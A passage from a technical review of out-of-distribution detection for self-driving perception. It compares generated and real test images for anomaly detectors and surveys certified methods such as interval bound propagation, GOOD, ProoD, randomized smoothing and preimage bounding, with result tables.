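When people compared images with guided and random placement, they preferred the guided one in 43% of cases and the random one in 18%, and had no clear preference in the rest.

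A tester can also use inpainting to compare how a detector handles the same kinds of object in different surroundings, which would be close to impossible with real photographs. De Jorge and colleagues inserted 25 kinds of outlier into images from Cityscapes, from an Indian driving dataset and from ACDC, the set of real bad-weather images. They tested detectors that score every pixel and reported the false alarm rate, here the share of familiar pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outlier pixels. For one detector, Mask2Anomaly trained with pasted objects, the rate was 0.5% on Cityscapes, 1.0% on the Indian images and 6.2% in bad weather. The increase comes mostly from the surroundings, because the kinds of object were the same.

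### Generated images for training, real ones for testing

*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ComsAmy, a benchmark that comes with an image generator but whose test images are 468 real photographs from the internet. They show 48 types of anomaly in seven kinds of landscape, and 218 of them show bad weather. An object counts as an anomaly only if it belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, is on the roadway or could move onto it, and is large or heavy enough for a collision to affect the car. A billboard beside the road therefore doesn't count. This definition is closer to a safety requirement than one based on unfamiliarity alone.

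The generated anomalies are used only for training. Xia and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 25,051 objects from prompts such as "One dog in the wild", and a second model to cut each object out of its background. They added 19,449 objects from COCO. A third model then placed the objects in Cityscapes images and adjusted their size and lighting to fit.

They tested the effect on RPL, a detector that adds a small trained module to a segmentation model. The table gives RPL's false alarm rate on three sets of real photographs. RoadAnomaly is an older set of 60 web images, and Fishyscapes Lost & Found is a relabeled part of LostAndFound.

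| Version of RPL | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RoadAnomaly | ComsAmy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with pasted objects | 3.7% | 25.7% | 50.7% |
| Trained with the generator's images | 1.7% | 24.8% | 43.0% |
| The same, with a new anomaly score | 1.6% | 21.2% | 39.8% |
| The same, with a new training objective too | 1.1% | 16.7% | 38.8% |

The generator helped on all three sets, though barely on RoadAnomaly. Using more training objects also helped. The final version's false alarm rate on ComsAmy was 38.8% with the full set of objects and 48.8% with a quarter of them. Even the best result is not good enough for use in a car, because to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, the detector has to flag more than a third of the familiar ones, and 47.3% of them in bad weather.

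These results are on real photographs, so they can't be due to the detector recognizing the generator's style. *ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated training and test data less strictly. Liu and colleagues generated 10,230 training images with 93 kinds of anomaly and picked 1,200 of them by hand as a test set. A detector trained on the larger set and scored on the smaller one is tested on images from the same generator with the same kinds of object, and on the same pictures unless somebody removes the duplicates. Liu and colleagues also tested their trained detectors on real photographs, where the gains were small. One detector's false alarm rate on Fishyscapes Lost & Found fell from 3.97% to 3.52%.

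On the 1,200 generated images, four detectors had an average false alarm rate of 7.8% in clear weather and 11.0% in bad weather. RPL was one of the four, and the version trained with pasted objects had rates of 43.6% and 61.4% on ComsAmy's real photographs. The two sets also contain different scenes and objects, so generation doesn't explain the whole gap. Detection was harder in bad weather on both sets, but the rates differ so much that a developer shouldn't use a figure from generated images in a safety budget.

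### Detectors that react to the editing

Pasted objects may have sharp edges or the wrong lighting, and a detector can score well by detecting either flaw. Blum and colleagues have evidence of this from their benchmark. They planned to renew one part of it every three months with cut-outs from the web, and between March and June 2019 they made the pasting more realistic by adding motion blur, depth blur and glow. The table shows the average precision of six detectors before and after this change, and on real photographs. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged pixels that belong to outliers, averaged over thresholds.

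| Detector | Pasted, March | Pasted, June | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned density of the model's features | 78.9% | 41.9% | 4.3% |
| Extra "unknown" class | 52.9% | 56.8% | 10.3% |
| Bayesian network | 52.1% | 54.7% | 9.8% |
| Distance to nearest training features | 50.4% | 36.5% | 3.5% |
| Dirichlet network | 27.7% | 43.6% | 34.3% |
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 23.6% | 23.8% | 2.9% |
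| Random scores | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

The two detectors that rely on the model's internal features lost a lot of precision in June, while the others held steady or improved. The feature-based detectors had probably been reacting partly to the crude pasting. The June set also had new objects, but if those had been harder to detect, the other detectors should have lost precision too.

The order of the detectors in the last column can be compared with the other columns, but the levels can't, because the real objects are much smaller. Learned density ranked first on the March set and fourth on real photographs, while the Dirichlet network ranked fifth on the March set and first on real photographs. The rank correlation with real photographs (1 means the same order) is 0.26 for the March set and 0.83 for the June set. Six detectors are too few for a precise figure, but better pasting seems to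 have brought the test's ranking closer to the ranking on real photographs.

The most direct control is to insert familiar objects by the same method. If a detector flags 90% of inserted sofas but only 5% of inserted cars, it is probably reacting to the sofas. If it also flags 70% of the inserted cars, it may mostly be detecting signs of editing. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, inpainted cars into Cityscapes images and found that segmentation models responded to them much as they did to real cars, and very differently from how they responded to inpainted outliers. De Jorge and colleagues include inserted cars and people in their test sets for the same reason. The control is imperfect because a diffusion model has presumably been trained on far more images of cars on roads than of arcade machines on roads, so it may leave fewer flaws around a car.

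Another control is to test on images from several unrelated generators, plus whatever real images the team has. De Jorge and colleagues trained RPL in four ways, and its false alarm rates show why one generator isn't enough:

| Outliers used in training | Diffusion-made test set | Fishyscapes Lost & Found (real) | SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 66.3% | 39.6% |
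| Pasted COCO objects | 0.7% | 3.2% | 18.1% |
| Diffusion-made, COCO classes | 0.4% | 1.6% | 46.8% |
| Diffusion-made, street hazards | 0.5% | 2.7% | 26.9% |

Training with the diffusion-made COCO classes gives the best result on the diffusion-made test but the worst on the last set, behind even the version trained without outliers. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the last set differs too much from Cityscapes in other ways for realistic training objects to help. That may be right, since the same training gave the best result on Lost & Found. But a team with only the diffusion-made test would not have detected the problem.

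Two generators count as unrelated only if they share few components. Two programs that both use Stable Diffusion may leave the same traces, so a better pair would be a diffusion model and a 3D renderer.

### Missing objects and impossible scenes

A road test needs images of objects that don't belong on roads, but a generator may produce these poorly because its training pictures may contain many sofas in living rooms and hardly any on highways. Better models don't necessarily fix this. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025), which describes a dataset of objects inserted in fitting and unfitting places, reports that stronger inpainting models such as Flux and Qwen Image tend to lose the ability to generate objects that don't belong in the scene.

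The automatic check can narrow the selection further. De Jorge and colleagues keep an image only if the segmentation model recognizes the inserted object. This removes failed drawings, but probably also some valid objects that are half hidden, oddly shaped or hard to see. The remaining objects may therefore be easier to detect than real hazards. Someone also has to type the name of each object, so the test covers only hazards that someone has thought of.

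Other outputs aren't valid road scenes. Loiseau and colleagues placed 42 kinds of object, from bottles to dolphins, at random positions in the lower three quarters of Cityscapes images. Some results had glaring colors or showed only an animal's head. They picked 656 of the best images by hand from 23,040, but stopped for lack of time and say many good ones remain. A safety team would do better to have people reject impossible scenes than pick attractive ones, because picking the clearest images may remove the difficult cases. The reviewers shouldn't know which images the detector missed, or they may be tempted to call those images invalid.

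### Agreement with real outliers

Loiseau and colleagues also checked whether generated outliers lead to the same conclusions as real ones. They took 40 segmentation models trained only on Cityscapes and computed two simple anomaly scores for each pixel, one from the entropy of the output probabilities and one from the largest raw output. They computed AUROC and three other detection measures for every model on both the generated images and the real photographs of RoadAnomaly21.

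The correlation between results on generated and real images was about 0.8 on most measures with the 656 hand-picked images, and somewhat weaker with all 23,040. Hand-picking the images made almost no difference when they were used for training. RbA, an established detector, had a false alarm rate of 11.8% when trained without outliers, 8.1% with the hand-picked images and 8.2% with all of them. So showing that a generator's images are good training data doesn't show that they make a good test.

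A correlation of 0.8 is good enough to weed out weak models early, which is the use Loiseau and colleagues recommend for now. It is less helpful for choosing between two good detectors with similar results. It also doesn't show how high the miss rate is. If every detector missed exactly twice as many real outliers as generated ones, the correlation would be 1, and a detector that missed 0.4% of the generated outliers would miss 0.8% of the real ones. That detector would meet the 0.5% allowance from the earlier safety budget on generated outliers but exceed it on real ones. The study also varied the segmentation model and used simple scores, so it isn't clear that the agreement extends to detectors trained on outliers.

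More recent comparisons come from factory inspection, where the anomalies are scratches and dents. *ASBench* (2025) compares generated defects with real ones on five datasets, using six standard measures of image quality and similarity. None of the measures had a strong linear correlation with detection performance. One reason is that most of them assess the whole image, while a defect covers only a small part. A good realism score therefore can't replace testing the detectors on both generated and real defects.

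*Synthesis4AD* (2026) generates defects in 3D scans and compares them with real defects using the internal features of a detection model. In a two-dimensional plot of those features, its generated defects lie closer to the real ones than those of two competing methods do. This is encouraging, but the features come from the model *Synthesis4AD* trained, and such plots can distort distances. The same comparison using features from an unrelated model would be stronger evidence.

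A team can run several of its own detectors on a small set of real outliers and on generated outliers of the same kinds, sizes and distances, then check whether the detectors' ranking and miss rates agree across the two sets. If they do, the generated images are reasonable evidence for cases that fall between the real ones, such as the same crate at an intermediate distance. They are weaker evidence for kinds of object missing from the real set.

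### Searching for silent failures

Random generation spends most of its images on cases that the detector handles well. A search uses the results so far to choose the next image. The tester describes a scene by a list of settings z, such as the kind of object, its size, its distance and the light, and looks for

a setting z such that the monitored model errs on G(z) and s(G(z)) ≤ τ

G(z) is the image the generator produces from the settings z, s is the detector's score, and τ is the threshold above which the detector rejects an image. A yes-or-no result gives the search little guidance, so the tester replaces "errs" with a graded measure, such as how confidently the model labels a crate as road. The program generates a batch of images, keeps those with the most confident errors and the lowest detector scores, changes their settings slightly, and repeats.

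In an older, simpler version, researchers generate many artificial outliers and keep the ones Steinbuss and Böhm call "hidden outliers", which are detectable only if the detector looks at the right combination of attributes. For example, a monitor that checks brightness and sharpness separately will accept an image in which both values are ordinary but never occur together in the training data. Researchers study which properties of the data make hidden outliers common, and can then look for combinations of attributes in which they are rare.

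People have to inspect every failure that a search finds, because the search also finds faults in the generator. If the generator fails to draw a crate that is in the label, the model seems to have missed the crate and the detector seems to have wrongly raised no alarm, although both were right. The same happens if the crate is too dark for anyone to see.

One valid failure disproves a claim that the detector catches every crate within the ODD. It doesn't show how often such failures happen, because the search looked for difficult settings rather than common ones. Ten failures may also be near-duplicates that differ only by a few centimeters in the crate's position.

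A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. After 2,000 attempts without a failure, the tester knows only that this search found none with this generator and these settings. A failure may require an object that the generator can't draw or a setting that the tester left out, or the search may have stayed in one region. Because each attempt depends on earlier ones, the results also don't give a bound on the miss rate, whereas 2,000 independent random images would give one for the population they came from.

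When a search finds no faults in a detector, testers can check how strong that evidence is by planting a fault. They make a copy of the detector that ignores, say, every crate more than 60 m away on the left side of the road, and run the same search on it with the same budget. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find faults in the real detector is weak evidence that there are none. If it finds the planted fault, the testers have some reason to think the real detector has no fault of similar size and kind among the scenes the generator can produce.

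## What can be proved about a detector

A proof about a detector covers every input in a set, even if the set holds more images than any computer could test, whereas a search through 2,000 generated scenes doesn't show what the detector will do with the next one. To write a proof, the developer has to define the set with a formula and reason from the weights of the trained network, which is much harder than running the network.

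Researchers who prove things about detectors mostly use a familiarity score s(x), such as the model's confidence. The detector then accepts an input x if the score is above the threshold τ and rejects it otherwise. Three kinds of statement can become theorems:

1. The detector rejects every slightly changed version of a known outlier z. In symbols, s(z′) ≤ τ for every z′ that differs from z by at most ε in each pixel value.
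2. Confidence falls far from the training data. For a classifier with K classes, the highest probability approaches 1/K, a plain guess, as the input moves away.
3. Everything that the detector accepts lies inside a stated region R. If s(x) > τ, then x is in R.

The statement about R has the same form as Cheng and colleagues' requirement that every accepted input lie inside the ODD. But a camera image is a list of pixel values, so R has to be a region of pixel values, and nobody knows how to define "a rural road in daylight" as such a region.

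### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation is the easiest way to prove that a detector rejects every input near an outlier. It replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it, and passes the intervals from layer to layer. For a layer with weights W and offsets b, the upper ends u and lower ends l are

u = ReLU(W⁺u′ + W⁻l′ + b)

l = ReLU(W⁺l′ + W⁻u′ + b)

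Here u′ and l′ are the ends from the previous layer, W⁺ keeps only the positive weights, and W⁻ only the negative ones. ReLU, a common network function, replaces negative numbers with zero. The upper end uses l′ for the negative weights because multiplying by a negative weight gives the largest result when the input is smallest.

Take a tiny detector with two inputs, and an outlier at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2. Each input may vary by 0.1.

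| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Score h₁ − h₂, from the intervals | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Score h₁ − h₂, exact | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Suppose the detector accepts inputs that score above 0.4. It rejects every input in the range, because the score never exceeds 0.3. The interval method can't prove this, because its upper bound on the score is 0.5. To reach 0.5, x₁ would have to be 0.6 when the network computes h₁ and 0.4 when it computes h₂, and the method doesn't account for both using the same x₁. In the exact calculation, x₁ cancels out and the score is 0.5 − 2x₂. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that the detector accepts an input it should reject.

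If the tester splits the range of x₁ and treats 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 as separate cases, the upper end is 0.4 in both, which is just enough for the proof. But even a small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would give 2³⁰⁷² cases.

Depth also makes the intervals wider. Before the ReLU, the width of a neuron's output interval is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 3, an initial width of 0.02 can grow to about 5 after five layers and to 70 million after twenty. Interval bounds are therefore useless for most ordinary networks, but they become useful when developers train the network to keep them narrow.

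### Low confidence far from the data

A classifier built with ReLU layers tends to become more confident as its input moves away from the training data. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many pieces, so some of them extend to infinity. The network is linear on each piece, so on the infinite ones the gap between two class scores usually grows in proportion to distance. If the gap is 0.1 times the distance, a two-class model is 73% confident at a distance of 10 and more than 99.99% confident at 100.

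When they wrote *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein knew of only one earlier method with guarantees for outliers, Meinke and Hein's Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). CCU adds two density models to the classifier, one for familiar inputs and one for outliers, each a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. It is trained to label familiar images correctly and to give low confidence on a collection of outliers. Far from the training data, the density models determine the prediction, and the class probabilities provably become equal.

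CCU can also limit the confidence around images of pure noise. It guarantees nothing around real photographs, because Gaussian mixtures describe images too crudely. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CCU model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, as outliers. The AUROC was 0.930 on unaltered images and fell to 0.233 when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

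The guarantee about distance is also of limited use for cameras. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no camera image can be arbitrarily far from the others, and a theorem about the limit at infinity doesn't cover any image a car could receive.

### GOOD and certified rejection near outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues wanted guarantees near realistic outliers. Their method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), includes the interval calculation in training. It minimizes

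average classification loss on familiar images + κ × average of log(B(z)²/2 + 1) over training outliers z

Each pair of classes has an upper bound on the gap between their scores anywhere within ε of z, and B(z) is the largest of these bounds. If B(z) is zero, all the class scores are equal throughout that neighborhood, so the confidence is 1/K. The factor κ sets the weight of the second term.

After training, the same interval bounds give a certified upper limit on the model's confidence around each outlier. With ten classes, if no class score can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 23%. For one picture of a chimpanzee, a GOOD model trained on CIFAR-10 had a certified limit of 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of the original.

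The ordinary AUROC uses the original outliers. The worst-case AUROC replaces each of them with the version within ε that the detector scores as most familiar, and leaves the familiar images unchanged. Nobody can compute the worst-case AUROC exactly for a realistic network, so researchers calculate upper and lower limits. An attack that searches for harmful changes to the outliers gives the upper limit, because a stronger attack might reduce the AUROC further. The interval bounds give the lower limit, called the guaranteed AUROC. In the table, GOOD-100 applies the worst-case loss to all the training outliers, and GOOD-80 applies it only to the easiest 80%. Outlier exposure trains the network to give low confidence on outliers, without using bounds.

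| Familiar images | Outliers | Method | ε | Ordinary AUROC | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing | GOOD-100 | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Letters | GOOD-100 | 0.3 | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | GOOD-100 | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 0.01 | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
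| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD-80 | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD-100 | 0.01 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The house-number result is close to ideal, since even the worst small changes hardly help an outlier evade detection. The result for letters shows that an excellent ordinary score can guarantee little about the worst case. GOOD-100 was trained without letters and still separated them from digits with an AUROC of 0.990, but the proven lower bound on its worst-case AUROC is 0.033. The true worst case lies between 0.033 and 0.538. The large radius may be part of the reason, since a change of 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white, and some letters already look like digits.

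On CIFAR-10, a stronger guarantee reduced ordinary performance, probably because the training outliers were contaminated. They came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge web collection, and even after filtering they included objects from the CIFAR-10 classes. The GOOD-100 objective therefore required low confidence on some familiar objects. GOOD-80 avoids much of this conflict by dropping the worst-case requirement for the outliers that are hardest to tell from familiar images.

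GOOD-80 classified 90.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 90.7% for outlier exposure, a small loss for a certified method. But the GOOD models all had to be fairly shallow, because deeper ones would have had loose bounds. Ordinary networks without that restriction reached about 95%.

### ProoD, a certified discriminator beside a classifier

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, moved the proof into a separate small network. This discriminator estimates the probability q(x) that x is familiar. ProoD, as they call the whole system, combines it with the classifier's probability c(y | x) for each class y:

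p(y | x) = q(x) · c(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

The classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so the combined confidence can't exceed q(x) + (1 − q(x))/K. With ten classes, if the interval bounds show that q is at most 0.2 everywhere near an outlier, the confidence there is at most 0.28. The proof uses no other fact about the classifier, so it holds for a classifier of any size or depth.

The discriminator computes a raw score g(x), which a standard function turns into q(x). Training minimizes

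average of log(1 + e^(−g(x))) over familiar images + average of log(1 + e^(ḡ(z))) over training outliers

where ḡ(z) is the interval upper bound on g near the outlier z. Meinke and colleagues then fix the discriminator and train the classifier with outlier exposure, using the combined probability p. On ordinary outliers the classifier already has low confidence, and if an attacker pushes that confidence up, the discriminator limits the damage.

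ProoD also has a guarantee for inputs far from the data. The weights in the discriminator's last layer are all negative, and the ReLU values that feed into it are never negative. If any of those values grows without limit as the input moves outward, g falls without limit, q approaches zero, and every class probability approaches 1/K. The theorem assumes that at least one of the values grows this way, which held in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

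They used ε = 0.01 throughout. Restricted ImageNet contains full-size photographs of nine types of animal.

| Familiar images | Outliers | Model | Ordinary AUROC | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | ProoD | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Discriminator alone | 0.726 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
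| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | Outlier exposure | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | ProoD | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | ProoD | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

ProoD detected ordinary outliers almost as well as outlier exposure did, and its accuracy on Restricted ImageNet was 97.25%. Its performance under attack is close to the guaranteed level, so a tighter bound would hardly improve the guarantee, and a better discriminator is needed. On CIFAR-100 the guarantee is worse than random scoring, and the attack confirms that this reflects a real weakness in the detector rather than a loose bound.

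These results date from 2020 and 2021. Even a good guaranteed AUROC would not be enough for a safety budget, because the budget limits the miss rate at one threshold. Meinke and colleagues also looked for a provable limit on FPR95 under attack, and found that no method at the time, including theirs, could give a useful one. A developer could therefore not use these certificates to show that the detector misses at most 0.5% of model errors.

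The certificates of GOOD and ProoD are also one-sided, limiting misses but not false alarms caused by small changes to familiar images. Meinke and colleagues chose this approach because training for robustness around familiar images usually reduces accuracy.

### Certificates from random noise

In randomized smoothing, the developer adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and uses the average output or the most common answer. This doesn't require analyzing the calculations inside the network. The smoothed answer can't change abruptly, because two nearby inputs produce almost the same collection of noisy copies.

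The method works for any classifier, including a detector that answers only "accept" or "reject". If the noise has standard deviation σ and the detector rejects a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, then the smoothed detector also rejects every input within a distance of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.975, r is 0.196. This is the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values, so the whole change may fall on one value or spread over many. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small color image, it allows only 0.0035 per value, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

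A tester has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated statistical confidence. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure, includes this uncertainty in the formula for classifiers with many classes. It uses a lower confidence limit for the probability of the most likely class and an upper one for the runner-up.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) smooths any classifier's confidence on outliers. It proves that the smoothed confidence can rise by at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ, per unit of distance. With σ = 0.25, if the smoothed confidence on an outlier is 0.3, it can rise to at most 0.46 within a distance of 0.05.

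Their main theorem is weaker than this step in its proof. It applies only if the confidence p is above one half, and it limits confidence to p + 0.8 · Φ⁻¹(p) within a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.6 the limit is 0.80. For p = 0.7 it is 1.12, which is no restriction, since a probability can't exceed 1. A detector gives low confidence to the outliers it handles well, so for them a tester should use the limit per unit of distance directly.

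Franco and colleagues note that the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, so a car would have to run the smoothed version. At ten frames per second and 1,000 noisy copies per frame, it would run the network 10,000 times a second. Their full system, DISTRO, adds a certified discriminator like ProoD's and a diffusion model that removes noise from the image before classification. The diffusion model does this in a single step, because repeated steps would redraw the image and in effect determine its class.

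More recent work has refined the method for classifiers. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new certified radius from how quickly the network's output can change, to bring the guarantees closer to the robustness measured with attacks in practice. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that smoothing has so far scaled to larger models and datasets better than exact verification. To reduce computation, it computes certificates for fewer inputs and uses a faster substitute to accept the rest. The guarantee then becomes statistical, meaning that on average over future data, the substitute rarely accepts an input that lacks the required robustness.

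*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) returns to smoothing for OOD detectors, but tests its method against attacks and provides no certificates. Its detector, ROSS, takes the median score of 25 noisy copies of the input and also measures how much the scores vary, since outliers' scores tend to be less stable. The table compares one existing score with and without ROSS on CIFAR-10 when an attacker tries to make outliers look familiar.

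| Largest change per pixel value | AUROC without ROSS | AUROC with ROSS | FPR95 without ROSS | FPR95 with ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.695 | 0.810 | 79.0% | 51.1% |
| 4/255 | 0.435 | 0.746 | 96.0% | 60.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.179 | 0.588 | 99.6% | 82.0% |

ROSS helps a lot. It scores about as well against attacks that try to cause false alarms, but the gain is smaller because the original score withstood those attacks better. These figures are upper limits on worst-case performance, which better attacks can lower. When Meinke and colleagues used better methods to attack two earlier defenses, ACET and ATOM, they found both much less robust than the ATOM paper had claimed.

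### How small a small change is

A radius of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each of the 3,072 values in a small color image can therefore move up or down by up to two steps, which gives up to 5³⁰⁷² different images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. These images all look the same to a person, but no test could cover them all.

Ordinary changes on the road alter the image by far more than the certified radius. The fog in the earlier worked example brightens a dark car by 0.11 at a distance of 10 m, eleven times that radius, and by far more at 100 m. If a crate moves sideways by one pixel, the values along its edges can change by as much. Sensor noise can be small enough to fall within the radius, but it is random and would hardly ever produce the worst case. The certificates are mainly useful against somebody who deliberately alters the image,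 a threat that the SOTIF standard does not cover.

A proof can sometimes cover larger changes if they have a formula. The fog model from the corruption tests has a single variable, the density β. A tester could divide the range from thin to thick fog into narrow slices, calculate the lowest and highest value of every pixel in a photograph within each slice, and run the interval calculation on each slice. From a visibility of 1 km down to 50 m, a few dozen slices would keep every pixel within 0.01 of the middle of its interval. If the calculation proves that the detector rejects the photograph in every slice, the detector rejects it at every simulated fog density in the range. It might still accept the scene in real fog, which the formula only approximates.

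A new kind of object has no such formula. For example, nobody has an agreed mathematical description of all the images that show a sofa. A developer can certify the neighborhoods of 1,000 sofa photographs, but the next sofa photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them.

A proof about the network's equations does not cover the computer that runs them. In the Monitizer tests, tiny rounding differences were enough to ruin one detector's results. Either the proof has to allow for rounding on the vehicle's processor, or the developer has to leave a margin between the proven bound and the threshold.

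### What a box monitor accepts

Instead of starting from particular outliers, a developer can try to describe everything that the detector accepts. With a box monitor, half of this work is already done. If a_j and b_j are the ends of the recorded range for neuron j, the monitor accepts an input x exactly when

a_j ≤ h_j(x) ≤ b_j for every neuron j

By construction, the monitor accepts every training image used to build the box. It also accepts any unfamiliar object whose neuron values all fall inside the box.

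Interval bounds work well with this rule because one neuron outside its range is enough to reject an input. Suppose h₁ in the tiny detector above was always between 0.6 and 0.9 on the training data. Near the outlier, h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so a box monitor provably rejects every input there. The proof doesn't need h₂, so it avoids the precision lost earlier by combining h₁ and h₂. For a monitor with several boxes, the tester has to find a neuron that is provably out of range for each box. In a deep layer, the intervals may be too wide to find any.

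The box is defined only in terms of neuron values, so a developer who wants to know which images fall inside it has to work backward through the network.

### Working backward from the output

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that lead to any of them. The preimage of the outputs that the detector accepts therefore contains every accepted input. Computing it exactly is impractical for most networks, but a larger region that is guaranteed to contain it is enough. If that region lies inside R, so does every input that the detector accepts.

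The tiny detector is simple enough to solve by hand. If both inputs range from 0 to 1, it accepts exactly the inputs for which x₂ is below 0.05 and x₁ is above 0.4 + x₂. The smallest box around this set runs from 0.4 to 1 in x₁ and from 0 to 0.05 in x₂, and is about 4% larger than the set itself. Because the box contains every accepted input, the detector must reject every input with x₂ of 0.05 or more. These inputs make up 95% of the input square and include the earlier outlier and its neighborhood. The tester doesn't have to name any outlier in advance to prove this.

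*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm called INVPROP that does this automatically. For a chosen direction, it finds a line that provably has all the accepted inputs on one side. Many such lines together enclose the accepted set. INVPROP repeatedly tightens the intervals inside the network using the condition on the output, which ordinary interval propagation ignores. This condition must consist of linear inequalities, as the limits of a box monitor do.

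Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a small classifier with two familiar classes and a third output for outliers. Its inputs were points in a plane. They enclosed the points that the classifier accepted as familiar, using 40 lines, and compared the area of the enclosed region with that of the true set:

| Method | Enclosed area ÷ true area | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | 1.47 | 1,562 seconds |
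| INVPROP | 4.39 | 3.8 seconds |
| INVPROP, plane split into four parts | 1.14 | 12.0 seconds |

Mixed-integer programming represents the network exactly, but it was over 100 times slower than INVPROP with the plane split into four. It also enclosed a larger area, because it used a single convex polygon, which can't closely follow the irregular shape of the accepted set. INVPROP's four polygons together fit that shape better.

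This demonstration is not yet a method for cameras. Kotha and colleagues expect boxes to work best when there are many inputs, and more complicated shapes to be difficult. They warn that splitting the input space may not scale. They ran INVPROP on an object detection network with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs, but only to prove that small input changes don't alter its answer. For road images, a box around the accepted set could contain nearly every possible image. Most pixels can be dark or bright in a familiar scene, so limits on individual pixels exclude very little.

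### Proofs over a learned model of the data

A network can learn an approximate formula for realistic images when nobody can write one. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a flow model, an invertible network that turns random numbers from a simple distribution into images and can calculate how probable any image is. It restricts the model's layers so that the most probable images, say the top 1%, correspond exactly to a simple shape around zero in the space of random numbers. A verification program takes that shape as its input set and checks the flow model and the classifier together as one network.

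This was tested on handwritten digits reduced to 10 by 10 pixels, with a separate flow model for each digit. One property to be verified was that the classifier is always confident about typical images of a digit. The verification program's counterexamples were meaningless noise without the flow model, but with it they looked like real sevens and eights, which would be far more useful to a developer.

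In a second check, closer to OOD detection, Abu Zaid and colleagues tested whether the classifier had low confidence on atypical images. They searched the least typical part of the distribution, leaving out the outermost 1% to keep the search finite. (One passage gives the condition for the most typical 1% instead, probably by mistake.) The classifier failed because it labeled some odd-looking digits with high confidence. Whether that is a fault depends on the requirement, because a detector meant to flag only model errors need not reject an odd-looking zero that the model classifies correctly.

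The same approach could prove that an OOD detector accepts every input in the most typical 90% of the distribution, which the certificates near outliers do not cover. Such a proof would limit false alarms. It would still depend on the flow model, which may give a low probability to an ordinary street or a high one to something absent from its training data. Learned densities have been unreliable measures of familiarity on roads, as the Fishyscapes results showed.

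The method also can't yet handle camera images. The verification programs Marabou and ERAN both proved a property of classifiers with up to 15 layers within seconds. But when the input set grew, Marabou hit its 200-second time limit on a case that ERAN, which uses a faster approximation, proved in 20 milliseconds. Even these proofs covered only part of the most typical 1%, because ERAN couldn't represent the whole shape.

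### Theorems that assume a form for the data

A certificate for a trained network follows from its weights and holds regardless of how the data are distributed. Other theorems give the best possible detector under an assumption about the data. They apply to the whole distribution, not just to small neighborhoods, but only as far as the assumption is true.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume that the familiar inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with a different center for each class but the same spread. They define the ideal detector as one that rejects an input when the probability density of familiar data there is below a limit. Their score, GEM, is

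GEM(x) = log Σ_j exp(−½ · D_j(x))

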